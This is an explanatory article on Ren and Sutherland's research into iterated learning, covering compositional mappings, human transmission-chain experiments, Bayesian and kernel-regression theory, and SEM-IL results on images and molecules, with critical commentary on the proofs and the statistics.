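# Danica Sutherland and Yi Ren on iterated learning, compositional generalization and bias amplification

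## What iterated learning is, and how Ren and Sutherland came to use it

Iterated learning is a model of cultural evolution in which each learner learns from examples produced by the previous learner. The standard example is language, which children learn from adults who learned it the same way. In the late 1990s, several researchers began simulating such chains on computers to see how repeated copying changes a language. Yi Ren has since applied the model to neural networks, first at the University of Edinburgh and then in a PhD at the University of British Columbia (UBC) under the computer scientist Danica Sutherland. He and Sutherland, with various co-authors, have used it to study how to get a network to handle new combinations of familiar features and what happens when language models learn from text that language models wrote.

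The first problem involves an ability called compositional generalization. For example, Ren, Galkin and colleagues (2023) write in *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* that a learner that has seen red squares and blue circles should understand a red circle the first time it sees one. Neural networks often fail at this, though people find it easy.

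The formal version starts from generating factors, the underlying features, such as colour and shape, that determine an input and its label. An input x is a function of the factors that matter for the task, G, and of irrelevant details, O. The label y is a function of G and possibly some independent noise. If the task is to read a coloured digit, G is the digit's identity and O covers its colour, stroke and angle. Both functions stay the same from training to test, but the mix of factors can change. In the hardest case, the test contains no combination of factors that occurred in training.

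### A world of four objects

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, use a toy example that is small enough to count by hand. It has four objects (a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle) and four messages (00, 01, 10 and 11). A mapping assigns one message to each object. Here are three of them:

| Object | Compositional | Holistic | Degenerate |
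|---|---|---|---|
| blue box | 00 | 10 | 00 |
| blue circle | 01 | 01 | 00 |
| red box | 10 | 00 | 00 |
| red circle | 11 | 11 | 00 |

In the compositional mapping, the first digit always stands for colour and the second for shape. A learner that knows this and has seen only the red box (10) and the blue circle (01) can name the red circle without having seen it. The holistic mapping also gives every object its own message, but its first digit is 1 for the blue box and the red circle and 0 for the other two. That digit stands for neither colour nor shape, so a learner has to memorize it for each object. The second digit still stands for shape. This world is so small that every holistic mapping has one digit that stands for colour or shape, but in a larger world a typical holistic mapping has no reusable parts. The degenerate mapping gives every object the same message, so it is trivial to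 learn but useless for telling objects apart.

Each of the four objects can take any of four messages, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 mappings. Only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of them are one-to-one. Of these, 8 are compositional, because there are two ways to choose which digit carries colour, two ways to write the colours and two ways to write the shapes. The other 16 are holistic. Of the mappings that aren't one-to-one, 4 are degenerate and 228 are partly ambiguous, meaning that some objects share a message but not all four share the same one.

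Compositional mappings get rarer very quickly as the number of objects grows. With two features of eight values each, there are 64 objects. If each message is two symbols from an alphabet of eight, there are roughly 10^89 one-to-one mappings from objects to messages, of which about 3.3 billion are compositional. A network that chose a one-to-one mapping at random would essentially never choose a compositional one.

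### One generation, and two pressures

Iterated learning is a proposal for how learners might get there anyway. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, divide each generation into three phases:

- In the imitation phase, a new learner studies examples that its predecessor produced, such as objects paired with messages. It sees a limited number of them, and this limit is the bottleneck.
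- In the interaction phase, the learner uses what it has learned to do a task, for example telling a partner which of several objects to pick. If its red box and red circle share a message, the partner will often pick wrongly, and the learner has to abandon or repair that mapping.
- In the transmission phase, the learner labels objects itself, and these labels become the next learner's examples.

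Imitation favors mappings with short descriptions, an effect researchers in this field call compressibility pressure. A degenerate mapping needs one rule. In the 64-object world, a compositional mapping needs about 16 entries, one for each value of each feature, and a holistic mapping needs 64. Interaction creates expressivity pressure, meaning that different objects need different messages. This rules out the degenerate mapping but doesn't favor a compositional mapping over a holistic one, because both give different objects different messages. Together, the two pressures favor the compositional mapping because it has the shortest description of the mappings that meet this requirement.

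The bottleneck gives compositional languages a further advantage. Smith, Kirby and Brighton, in *Iterated Learning* (2003), calculated how much of a language a learner can reproduce after seeing part of it. The learner can reproduce only the pairs it saw from a holistic language, but it can name any object in a compositional language once it has seen each of that object's feature values somewhere. If it has seen a given value with probability p, and objects have F features, it can name an arbitrary object with probability p^F. With 64 objects and 32 randomly drawn examples, the learner can name about 97% of objects in the compositional language and 40% in the holistic one. It has to invent or leave out whatever it can't reproduce, so holistic languages keep changing while compositional ones persist. This further advantage disappears if every learner sees every object.

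### Chains of people

The experimental method is much older than the computer models. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Frederic Bartlett studied memory in 1932 by asking each person in a chain to reproduce the previous person's version of a story or picture. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) used the same method with a miniature language in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*.

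Their participants learned "alien" words for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion. The first participant in each of four ten-person chains learned random strings of syllables. Each participant trained on 14 of the pictures and then labelled all 27, and those answers became the language for the next person. Nobody knew that their training material came from another participant, and many did not notice that the test included pictures they had never seen.

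In the first experiment people only learned and recalled, so there was pressure for the languages to be compressible but none for them to be expressive. The languages became much easier to copy. The average mismatch between a participant's labels and the predecessor's, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.75 from the start of the chain to the end, and some late participants reproduced every label perfectly, including those for pictures they had not trained on. They could do this because most of the words had disappeared. The four chains each began with 27 distinct words and ended with 2, 4, 5 and 4. In one chain, *tuge* came to mean anything that moved horizontally and *poi* anything that spiralled, while bouncing objects had different words for different shapes, and the words no longer distinguished colour. The team had expected compositional languages, as Kirby (2017) recounts in *Culture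 and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, but the languages moved towards the degenerate mapping instead.

The second experiment changed only the training set. Before each participant trained, the experimenters found any word that labelled more than one picture and removed all but one of those pictures, so no participant learned the same word for two pictures. These chains ended with 16, 12, 12 and 23 distinct words, and the words developed internal structure. By the ninth generation of one chain, each word had a part for colour, a part for shape and a part for motion, with one exception. For participants, the two experiments were practically identical. Kirby and colleagues use this to answer the worry that people were simply reproducing the grammar of their native language. If that were the whole explanation, the first experiment should have produced compositional languages too.

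In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) replaced the artificial filter with real communication. Two people learned the same language, then took turns as the director, who sent a word, and the matcher, who tried to pick the right picture. The pictures combined three shapes with four textures. In one condition, a new pair took over at each generation and learned from the previous pair's labels. In the other, the same pair kept playing. The changing pairs ended up with compositional languages, using, for example, a prefix for shape and a suffix for texture. The pairs who stayed together kept their random holistic words, which worked well because they had time to memorize them. The team also reproduced the pattern in a simulation with Bayesian agents, whose initial preferences are explicit.

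The 2008 experiment had few chains, but Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, cites a better-powered replication by Beckner, Pierrehumbert and Hay that again found compositional structure when both pressures were present. However, Carr, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open-Ended, Continuous World*, asked people to name triangles that could vary continuously. An artificial expressivity filter produced no compositional structure, while actual communication produced structure within words. The success of the 2008 filter may therefore depend on having pictures that already fall into neat categories.

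The other complication is that a language may not need new learners to become compositional. In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) had groups of four people talk in alternating pairs about a growing set of things. The groups developed compositional languages although no newcomers joined. The researchers suggest that memorizing unrelated labels becomes too hard when people have several partners to agree with and new things to name. On this account, compressibility pressure is still necessary, but passing the language to a new learner is only one way to create it.

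### From people to neural networks

Ren's 2020 paper, co-written with Simon Kirby and others but not Sutherland, applied the design to neural networks. In the naming game, a network called Alice sees an object and sends a short string of initially meaningless symbols. A second network, Bob, reads the string and picks an object from a set. Both receive a reward if Bob picks the object Alice saw.

At the start of every generation, Ren and colleagues reset both networks to random weights. The new Alice trained on object-message pairs from the old Alice, and the new Bob trained on the new Alice's messages. The two then played the game, which removed ambiguous messages. Finally, Alice labelled the objects to provide training data for the next generation.

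It wasn't obvious that this would work with neural networks, which might not share people's preference for patterns. The researchers tested this by giving fresh networks languages of varying regularity and measuring how quickly they learned them. They measured regularity by topological similarity, which is the correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are, taken over pairs of objects. A perfectly compositional language scores 1. Both Alice and Bob learned the more regular languages faster.

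A more useful finding was that when Alice learned an irregular language, its messages partway through training were more regular than the examples it was copying. It picked up the irregularities only later, so stopping the imitation phase early passes on a slightly more regular language than the one Alice received. The bottleneck in this setup is the amount of training. With too little imitation, each generation more or less starts from scratch, and with too much, it faithfully copies its predecessor's irregularities. Averaged over the last ten of 80 generations, topological similarity was 0.20 with 100 rounds of imitation for Alice, 0.94 with 2,000 and 0.84 with 8,000.

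The test of compositional generalization was whether Alice and Bob could communicate about objects kept out of training. With 8 of the 64 objects held out, networks that were never reset succeeded on 13.6% of rounds with the new objects. Resetting only Bob gave 9.4%, resetting only Alice 59.8%, and resetting both 84.7%. All four versions played almost perfectly on the objects they had trained on, so scores on those objects would have shown very little of this difference. The task was harder with fewer training objects. When half the objects were held out, success fell to 55.8% with both resets and 10.2% with none.

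These effects are large, but the setting was very simplified. Alice received each object as a ready-made list of its features, so the network never had to discover that colour and shape were the relevant factors. An earlier neural study, *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), suggests that the form of the input may matter. Compositional languages came to dominate with two kinds of input, one of them images, but did not develop with a third way of encoding the same information.

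### The work with Sutherland

The NeurIPS 2023 paper took up the harder case, in which a network has to find the factors in images or molecules for itself. Its method, SEM-IL, trains one part of a network to copy the internal code of its predecessor, then trains the whole network on the task. It does not use Alice and Bob. A short paper by Ren and Sutherland at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*, returned to why networks learn compositional mappings faster. The paper on bias amplification, which appeared at the main NeurIPS conference that year, applies iterated learning to language models that learn from their own or each other's output. Ren's September 2025 thesis has a chapter on simplicity and compositionality that draws on the 2023 and workshop papers.

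Ren's slides for a talk, *Neural Iterated Learning*, place the human experiments and the three conference papers in one series. Their common claim is that iterated learning gradually amplifies a bias the learner already has. In people and small networks this bias favours compositional mappings, but in language models it could be almost anything, good or bad, which is why a technique for improving generalization became a way of thinking about risks.

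Ren describes who did what in the preface to the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025). For the 2023 paper, Samuel Lavoie helped with the network layer that makes the internal code nearly discrete, and Mikhail Galkin helped with the networks for molecules. Sutherland and Aaron Courville, who also sat on Ren's supervisory committee, checked the theory and the results. For the workshop paper, Sutherland helped with the theory and with reorganizing the text. For the bias amplification paper, Linlu Qiu helped design the game used in the experiments, and Sutherland helped check the theory and the experiments. Ren says the coauthors shared the work of formulating the problem and writing in every case. Ren is first author on every paper, and the claims are those of the whole author teams, so they shouldn't be read as Sutherland's personal views.

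## Theory: what repeated copying favours

Ren, Sutherland and their co-authors argue mathematically that iterated learning amplifies a learner's bias. The 2023 paper counts mappings to show that compositional ones have unusually short descriptions, then uses a regression model to show that repeated copying removes detail. The 2024 paper treats each learner as a Bayesian reasoner and tracks how beliefs change from one learner to the next. All of these arguments prove something useful, but the papers' conclusions go beyond what they prove.

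### The ladder of compositionality

The 2023 paper first asks what a network's internal representation, z, has to contain. Ren and colleagues arrange the possibilities in a "ladder of compositionality", using the distinction between the generating factors G and the irrelevant details O:

| Stage | What z contains | Where the network should succeed |
|---|---|---|
| I | only part of G | nowhere, not even on the training data |
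| II | all of G and some of O | on new examples from the training distribution |
| III | exactly G | also when the mix of factors shifts, if training covered every combination in the test |
| IV | exactly G, with the same structure | also on new combinations |

A network at stage II may recognize cows partly by the grass behind them, and then fail on a cow at the beach. A network at stage III ignores the grass but can still have a holistic code. For example, the holistic mapping in the four-object world preserves only colour and shape, but it has no separate digit for each.

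Some training methods control how much information z carries about the input and the label. They can't move a network from stage III to stage IV, because reassigning the codes among the objects changes neither amount. That step needs a pressure that favours the orderly arrangement itself, and the paper proposes simplicity.

The ladder is a hypothesis, and its top rung may be stricter than necessary. The authors say in an appendix that a representation with cleanly separated factors is sufficient for good performance on a task but not necessary.

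### Counting and description length

Ren and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Suppose there are m factors with v values each. A compositional mapping assigns each factor to a position in the message, which can be done in m! ways, and each of that factor's values to a symbol, which can be done in v! ways per position. This gives m! × (v!)^m compositional mappings. With three factors of three values, that is 6 × 6³ = 1,296, out of 27! (about 10^28) one-to-one mappings.

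Distinguishing 1,296 mappings takes about 10.3 bits, and distinguishing 27! mappings takes about 93. The paper derives its figure by writing a compositional mapping as m lists of v symbols plus one list of m positions. Each symbol takes log₂ v bits and each position takes log₂ m, for a total of m·v·log₂ v + m·log₂ m bits, or about 19 here. The printed formula, v·log₂ v + m·log₂ m, omits the factor of m from the first term and gives 9.5 bits. That is too small, because only 1,023 binary strings have nine bits or fewer, which is not enough for 1,296 mappings.

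Kolmogorov complexity is defined only up to an additive constant, but adding a constant cannot correct the formula, because the shortfall grows with the number of factors and values. With ten factors of ten values each, the formula gives 66 bits, but at least 240 are needed. Ren repeats the formula unchanged in the thesis but rewords the proposition to compare only upper bounds on complexity.

The conclusion still holds after the correction. A compositional mapping needs about 19 bits plus a fixed overhead, while fewer than one in a thousand one-to-one mappings can have a description shorter than 83 bits. The gap is small in the four-object world (3 bits against 4.6) and large in the 64-object world (about 32 bits against 296).

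However, the proposition compares compositional mappings with a typical alternative, and some alternatives also have short descriptions. In one case the paper doesn't consider, the values of each factor are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and each symbol is the remainder when a weighted sum of all three factors plus a constant is divided by three. There are 303,264 one-to-one mappings of this kind, and each takes about 18 bits to specify. They include all 1,296 compositional mappings, but the other 99.6% are holistic. A general preference for short descriptions would therefore not be enough to favour compositional mappings. The learner also has to treat "one symbol per factor" as simpler than "each symbol mixes several factors".

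### Fitting the same function again and again

Even if compositional mappings are simple, a neural network does not necessarily prefer simple mappings. Ren and colleagues use a model that Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett published in 2020 to argue that repeated copying creates this preference. The model is kernel regression, which predicts outputs using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The first learner fits the true labels, with a penalty on complicated functions. Each later learner fits the previous learner's predictions under the same kind of penalty.

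The similarity measure determines a set of components, which are patterns of output across the training examples. Any set of labels is a weighted sum of these patterns. In generation t, fitting multiplies the weight of component j by d_j/(c_t + d_j). Here d_j measures how easily the model fits that pattern, and c_t is a positive number that reflects the strength of the penalty. Every factor is below 1, so every component shrinks, but the hard ones shrink much faster. With c fixed at 0.1, the fractions that remain are:

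| d | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | below 10^-15 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.000006 | below 10^-15 |

The easiest component is ten times better preserved than the hardest after one generation, and 100,000 times better after five. But the true labels enter only at the start, so nothing restores what copying removes. After 50 generations, less than 1% of even the easiest component is left, and the model predicts almost the same value for every input. The interaction phase prevents this by training each generation on the real task.

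The authors connect this to compositionality by comparing components to rules. With two factors of four values each, a holistic mapping needs 16 rules, one per object, while a compositional mapping needs 9: four for each factor and one for combining them. They reason that if copying leaves only a few active components, the learner has to reuse rules. This is an analogy, because the derivation doesn't show that the surviving components correspond to reusable rules.

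In the four-object world, the analogy would hold if the model's similarity measure were 1 for identical objects and halved for every feature on which two objects differ. The easiest component then gives every object the same output. Next come a component that depends only on colour and one that depends only on shape. The hardest gives one output to the blue box and red circle and the opposite output to the other two. In the holistic mapping, the digit that stands for neither colour nor shape has this same pattern. The values of d for the four components, in that order, are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 3 : 1. Copying would therefore wear away holistic detail first, then compositional structure, and finally leave a degenerate mapping.

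This works only because the similarity measure already depends on colour and shape. A network that takes pixels as input might treat quite different objects as similar. Repeated fitting also can't add a component that the first labels lacked. If the first labels contained only the holistic pattern, they would fade to nothing and never become a code for colour.

Other work analyses networks whose components change during training. In *A Linear Network Theory of Iterated Learning*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied linear networks, which are simple enough to derive the exact course of learning over generations. They found that compositional structure takes several generations to emerge, and that the result can beat a single network stopped at the best possible moment. This supports using a chain of learners over one well-tuned learner. They also found that iterated learning works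 only if the network has more than one layer of weights. Kernel regression has fixed components, much like a network with one layer, so the shrinkage in Ren and colleagues' model is probably not the whole mechanism.

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) shows a limit of iterated learning, which can uncover structure in the output labels but not regularity in the input features. The network has to train on an extremely large dataset to ignore input features that don't generalize, so Jarvis and colleagues call the result "weak systematic generalization". When the inputs are images, finding the right input features is a large part of the problem.

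### Bayesian learners

The 2024 paper drops the details of networks and looks only at beliefs. A learner starts with a prior, P₀(h), over hypotheses h about how inputs map to outputs. It then sees m examples from its predecessor and updates by Bayes' rule. In the proof by Ren and colleagues, the learner next commits to the likeliest hypothesis and generates m new examples from it. That hypothesis is the one that maximizes

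(1/m) log P₀(h) + the average of log p(d | h) over the m examples d.

The prior has a weight of 1/m, so it matters less when the learner sees more examples.

The proof of where this leads compares iterated learning with expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm for fitting models with hidden variables. The algorithm alternates between working out which hidden values are probable under the current parameters and choosing the parameters that best fit those values. In iterated learning, the examples correspond to the hidden values and the hypothesis to the parameters, so transmission corresponds to the first step and imitation to the second. Expectation-maximization never makes its objective worse. Since no outside data enter the chain, the objective is just the prior, so each new hypothesis should be at least as probable under the prior as the last.

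Their Proposition 1 follows from this. After enough generations, belief concentrates on a single hypothesis. This hypothesis is a stationary point, such as a local peak, of the prior restricted to hypotheses that survive the interaction phase. A perfect interaction phase sets the prior of every unusable hypothesis to zero, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Ren and colleagues call this bias amplification "inevitable" for a model that keeps learning from its own samples. It can help by making a slightly favoured good hypothesis dominate a bad one. But if two hypotheses are both good and one has a slightly higher prior, the other disappears and variety is lost. To counter this, they suggest stopping early or adding examples of the hypothesis that is disappearing.

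A few examples represent a hypothesis poorly, so the comparison with expectation-maximization is accurate only when m is large. This weakens the proof, because a large m can also stop the chain from changing. Suppose the examples represent the current hypothesis perfectly. The next learner moves to a rival only if the logarithm of the rival's prior divided by the current hypothesis's prior exceeds m times the rival's average loss of fit per example. If there are finitely many hypotheses and they all predict different data, a large enough m prevents every move, and the chain copies its first language forever, however low that language's prior. The proposition is safer when hypotheses vary continuously, because the chain can still move towards a peak in small steps, each roughly proportional to 1/m.

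### The simulation with 256 mappings

The authors illustrate the theory by reimplementing Kirby and colleagues' 2015 simulation with the 256 mappings of the four-object world. A mapping's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of characters needed to write it as a small grammar. A degenerate mapping takes 18 characters, a compositional one 43 and a holistic one 56.

Each learner, Alice, updates on its predecessor's examples and then plays a naming game with Bob, here a copy of Alice. Alice learns only from the successful rounds, so ambiguous mappings contribute few examples.

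On average over 15 runs, compositional mappings came to dominate whether the chain started from a holistic or a degenerate mapping. Without the game, a chain that started from a holistic mapping ended with degenerate ones. The human experiments showed the same contrast, but here the learners' initial preferences are known exactly.

The simulation is good evidence that the interaction phase determines which simple mapping prevails. It is weaker evidence of amplification, because its agents sample messages from their full range of beliefs, whereas each learner in the proof adopts its most likely hypothesis. Degenerate mappings also have the highest prior probability, so a chain that merely reproduced its prior would favour them too.

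### Sampling a hypothesis or choosing the likeliest

An older result shows that a chain of learners need not amplify their prior bias. Chazelle and Wang (2016) describe it in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* and credit it to Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish. Each learner picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its posterior belief, and generates examples from it for the next learner. If every learner sees the same number of examples, then under mild conditions the long-run frequency of each hypothesis equals its prior probability. The influence of the first language fades, and a hypothesis with a prior of 60% is chosen in 60% of generations over the long run.

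A small example, which comes from none of these papers, shows how much turns on this choice. There are two hypotheses, A with a prior of 0.6 and B with 0.4. Each learner passes on one example, which is either "a" or "b". A learner that holds A produces "a" except when noise flips it, and likewise for B. In the long run, the shares of A and B are:

| Learner | 10% noise | 45% noise |
|---|---|---|
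| samples from its posterior | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| picks the likeliest hypothesis | 50/50 | 100/0 |

With 10% noise, a learner that sees "b" compares 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for A with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for B, and picks B. If it sees "a", it picks A. The prior never changes the decision, so each learner has a 10% chance of switching, whichever hypothesis the previous learner held. The chain therefore spends half its time on each hypothesis, and the original bias disappears. With 45% noise, the comparison after "b" is 0.27 for A against 0.22 for B, so the learner picks A whatever it sees, as does every learner after it.

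The 10% case contradicts a step in the 2024 proof. Ren and colleagues argue that even when m = 1, the dominant hypothesis converges to the one with the highest prior. They rely on a result about the average value of a parameter, but unordered hypotheses such as A and B have no average.

In the 45% case, any prior above 0.55 for A would give the same 100/0 result. This supports the part of their claim that matters most for risk, that a slight preference has the same effect as a strong one. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, a 2007 paper by Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, made this point about human languages. As *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* explains it, cultural transmission often amplifies weak biases, so a nearly universal feature need not reflect a strong constraint in the mind. The strength of the bias may even be unrelated to how widespread the feature becomes.

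Amplification therefore depends on how learners choose a hypothesis and on how informative their data are. Proposition 1 applies to learners that pick the most likely hypothesis and whose examples are uninformative enough for the prior to determine that choice. It doesn't show that every model that learns from its own output will amplify its biases.

### The size of the bottleneck

Ren and colleagues use the 1/m weight to explain why earlier studies found that the bottleneck should be neither too tight nor too wide. Each learner's choice is noisy if it sees very few examples, but very many examples outweigh the prior, so each learner nearly reproduces its predecessor and change is slow.

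In the two-hypothesis example, more data can also weaken the final effect. With 45% noise and learners that pick the most likely hypothesis, A's share falls from 100% with one example to about 90% with three and 78% with eleven. With 10% noise and eleven examples, the long-run split is 50/50, but the chain switches hypothesis only about once in 3,400 generations, so over any realistic number of generations it would keep the hypothesis it started with.

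Chazelle and Wang calculated how much data is needed to preserve a language across generations of learners that each sample a hypothesis from their posterior. With a fixed number of examples per learner, the language is always lost eventually, because small chances of error add up over an endless chain. Increasing the number with the logarithm of the generation is enough to give every later learner a high probability of acquiring the original hypothesis, even if that hypothesis has a low prior. More examples are needed when the prior is lower or when a rival hypothesis produces similar data.

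## Experiments with image and molecule networks

In 2023, Ren and colleagues applied these ideas in SEM-IL, a method for networks that have to find the generating factors in raw inputs such as pixels.

### How SEM-IL works

The method splits a network into a backbone, which turns an input into an internal representation, z, and a task head, which turns z into a prediction. A simplicial embedding (SEM) layer between them makes z resemble a message written in symbols.

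The layer computes m lists of v scores from the backbone's output and turns each list into probabilities with a softmax function. If z_ij is the score of option j in list i, the probability of that option is

exp(z_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_ik / τ),

where the sum runs over all v options. The temperature, τ, controls how decisive the result is. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, but 0.993, 0.007 and almost zero at 0.2. At a low temperature, each list is therefore close to a choice of one symbol out of v, and the m lists together work like a message of m symbols. Because the probabilities still change smoothly with the scores, ordinary gradient training works through the whole network.

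The first generation simply trains this network on the task. Each later generation has three steps:

1. A new student backbone, usually with random weights, sees the training inputs without their task labels. For each input, the algorithm draws one symbol from each of the teacher's m probability lists, and the student learns to predict these symbols. This is the imitation phase.
2. The student gets a new, random task head, and both train on the real task. This is the interaction phase.
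3. The student becomes the teacher of the next generation.

As in the 2020 naming game, the bottleneck is the amount of imitation, because the student can see every training input.

### Why the labels are sampled

Sampling labels from the teacher's predicted probabilities, instead of always using its most probable symbol, also gives the student information about the teacher's confidence. If the teacher gives one symbol a probability of 0.98 for a red square, the student gets that label about 49 times out of 50. If the probability is split evenly between three symbols, the label keeps changing, which makes it harder to memorize.

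Ren and colleagues argue that a teacher tends to be confident about symbols that follow a general pattern, since networks learn such patterns sooner. Sampling would then pass on the regular parts of the code and add noise to the idiosyncratic ones. Sampling could also repair mistakes. Suppose a student has learned symbol 0 for blue circles, squares and stars, and the teacher is unsure about a blue apple. If the teacher samples 0 for the apple, the student learns it faster than it would learn another symbol, because 0 fits the pattern it has already learned.

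Their measurements partly support this explanation. Students usually learned the teacher's confident choices faster, and the probability they gave an unconfident choice sometimes settled below 0.3. When the team used the teacher's top choice instead of sampling, performance on new combinations was much worse.

However, the random draws themselves may not matter. Averaged over many draws, the loss on sampled labels equals the loss on the teacher's full probabilities, so a student trained to match those probabilities directly might do just as well. The ablation doesn't test this, because it compares sampling only with using the teacher's top choice.

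### Images

Each image in 3dShapes, the main image dataset, shows a coloured object in a room. Floor colour, wall colour and object colour have ten values each and object size has eight, which gives 8,000 combinations. The network has to output a weighted sum of these four factors; the object's shape and orientation are irrelevant. The researchers trained the network on some of the combinations and tested it on the others.

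They ran similar tests on dSprites, which has simple black-and-white shapes, and MPI3D, which has images of a robot arm with objects. With 20% of combinations in training, the mean squared errors on the test combinations, in thousandths, were:

| Method | 3dShapes | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.0 | 109.2 | 125.9 |
| Iterated learning alone | 33.2 | 56.4 | 110.8 |
| SEM alone | 21.4 | 108.8 | 116.5 |
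| SEM-IL | 5.2 | 40.1 | 73.4 |

SEM-IL reduced the baseline's error by 82% on 3dShapes, 63% on dSprites and 42% on MPI3D. On dSprites, iterated learning alone roughly halved the error and the SEM alone did almost nothing, although the paper's main text, which discusses 3dShapes, says that only the combination helps. Iterated learning can therefore help without a nearly discrete code. The dSprites experiments also used a smaller network, so either the images or the network could explain why the results differ.

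Each figure is an average of only four runs, and the runs varied a lot. The baseline's 28.0 on 3dShapes has a standard error of 11.8. Some of this variation is because each run had its own task and its own split of the combinations. Ren and colleagues report that SEM-IL beat the other methods on every task, which is more convincing than the averages alone.

The gains were weaker with only 2% of combinations in training. Error fell from 355.5 to 221.0 on 3dShapes, with standard errors above 120, and from 839.7 to 596.8 on dSprites, where iterated learning alone reached 630.2. On MPI3D, no method converged. The authors suggest that some feature values may never appear in such a small training set. That could explain part of the dSprites result, because 36 random combinations miss at least one value about a third of the time. It is very unlikely on 3dShapes, where 2% is 160 combinations and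 the chance of missing any value is below one in 100,000. The network may have had too few examples to learn which visual features matter.

To check whether better predictions came from a more compositional code, the team used topological similarity, the measure from the 2020 naming game:

ρ = Corr(d_z(z⁽ⁱ⁾, z⁽ʲ⁾), d_G(G⁽ⁱ⁾, G⁽ʲ⁾)).

For each pair of inputs, d_G counts the factors on which they differ and d_z counts the symbols on which their codes differ. In the four-object world, every compositional mapping scores 1 and every holistic mapping scores −0.5. The score is undefined for a degenerate mapping, which gives every input the same message.

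On 3dShapes, the network with only a SEM plateaued after about 200 passes through the data, and its score then slowly fell. SEM-IL stalled at the same point but then rose to a notably higher score. Iterated learning alone did not improve on the baseline. The best predictions came from a network first trained to reproduce the true factors, which would not be available in practice. This result supports the idea that a code resembling those factors helps.

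The team also tried a β-VAE, a standard method for learning separate factors by compressing and reconstructing images. It did worse than the baseline, although it seemed to recover some of the factors.

Other groups have also applied iterated learning to images. *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reported only a modest increase in compositionality. In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) had one network describe an image in symbols and another reconstruct the image from those symbols. Their new student learns to produce messages that lead to the same reconstruction as the teacher's, but it can use a different code. On 3dShapes and MPI3D, they report better reconstructions and higher topological similarity than earlier methods of this kind.

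### Molecules

Researchers know the factors behind these artificial images, but they rarely know them in real problems. Ren and colleagues therefore turned to predicting the properties of molecules, where a factor might be the presence of a particular chemical group. They used three public datasets:

- molhiv has about 40,000 molecules, and the task is to predict which ones inhibit HIV replication.
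- molpcba has about 400,000 molecules and 128 laboratory tests to predict.
- PCQM4Mv2 has about 4 million molecules, and the task is to predict an energy gap between electron orbitals.

The standard split puts molecules with different core structures into different sets, so test molecules can contain structures that never occurred in training. The backbones were GCN and GIN, two common networks for graph data, such as atoms joined by bonds. Higher scores are better for molhiv and molpcba. For PCQM4Mv2, whose test set is private, the table gives the validation error, so lower is better.

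| Backbone and dataset | Baseline | SEM alone | SEM-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, molhiv | 76.3 | 78.4 | 79.1 |
| GCN, molpcba | 22.1 | 25.9 | 27.2 |
| GCN, PCQM4Mv2 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| GIN, molhiv | 77.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| GIN, molpcba | 22.6 | 25.7 | 28.0 |
| GIN, PCQM4Mv2 | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.098 |

SEM-IL is best in every row, but most of the gain usually comes from the SEM. With GCN, the SEM alone provides about three quarters of the improvement on molhiv and molpcba. Iterated learning adds 0.7 points on molhiv, about the same as the standard deviation between the five runs. Its contribution is clearer on molpcba, at 1.3 points with GCN and 2.4 with GIN. Adding a similar layer without the softmax made little difference on these two datasets, so the SEM's benefit does not come just from extra parameters.

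The team also made the split harder by removing the half of the training data that most resembled the validation and test molecules. If iterated learning mainly helps with new combinations, its contribution should grow here. With GCN, it grew from 0.7 to 1.2 points on molhiv but fell from 1.3 to −0.2 on molpcba. With GIN, it shrank on molhiv and stayed at 2.4 points on molpcba. The molecule results show that SEM-IL is useful, but they are weak evidence that it works by improving compositional generalization.

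In a second test, the researchers froze each backbone and fitted a linear classifier to detect ten substructures, such as a benzene ring, from the representation z. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1, untrained networks averaged 0.73. After training on molhiv, the averages were 0.801 for the baseline, 0.836 with the SEM alone and 0.878 with SEM-IL.

The choice of task made an even bigger difference. After training on molpcba, the ordinary baseline reached 0.901. It still reached 0.895 with a tenth of the data, but fell to 0.831 with only one of the 128 prediction tasks. Ren and colleagues conclude that a demanding interaction phase is important, because a network that has to make many distinctions needs a richer code.

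They name slow training as the method's main drawback. Each generation has to relearn common features that its predecessor already knew.

### Vision-language models

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to photographs and captions in *Iterated Learning Improves Compositionality in Large Vision-Language Models*. They started with CLIP, a pair of networks that learns to match images with text. Such models have trouble telling "a girl in white facing a man in black" from "a girl in black facing a man in white".

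The researchers gave the image and language networks a shared codebook of 16,384 vectors and required every representation to be a sparse mix of them. Every 6,000 training steps, they replaced the language network with a randomly initialized one. They trained the new network to imitate the old one for 1,000 steps, then trained it with the image network for 5,000. They kept the same image network throughout because resetting the two networks alternately gave worse results.

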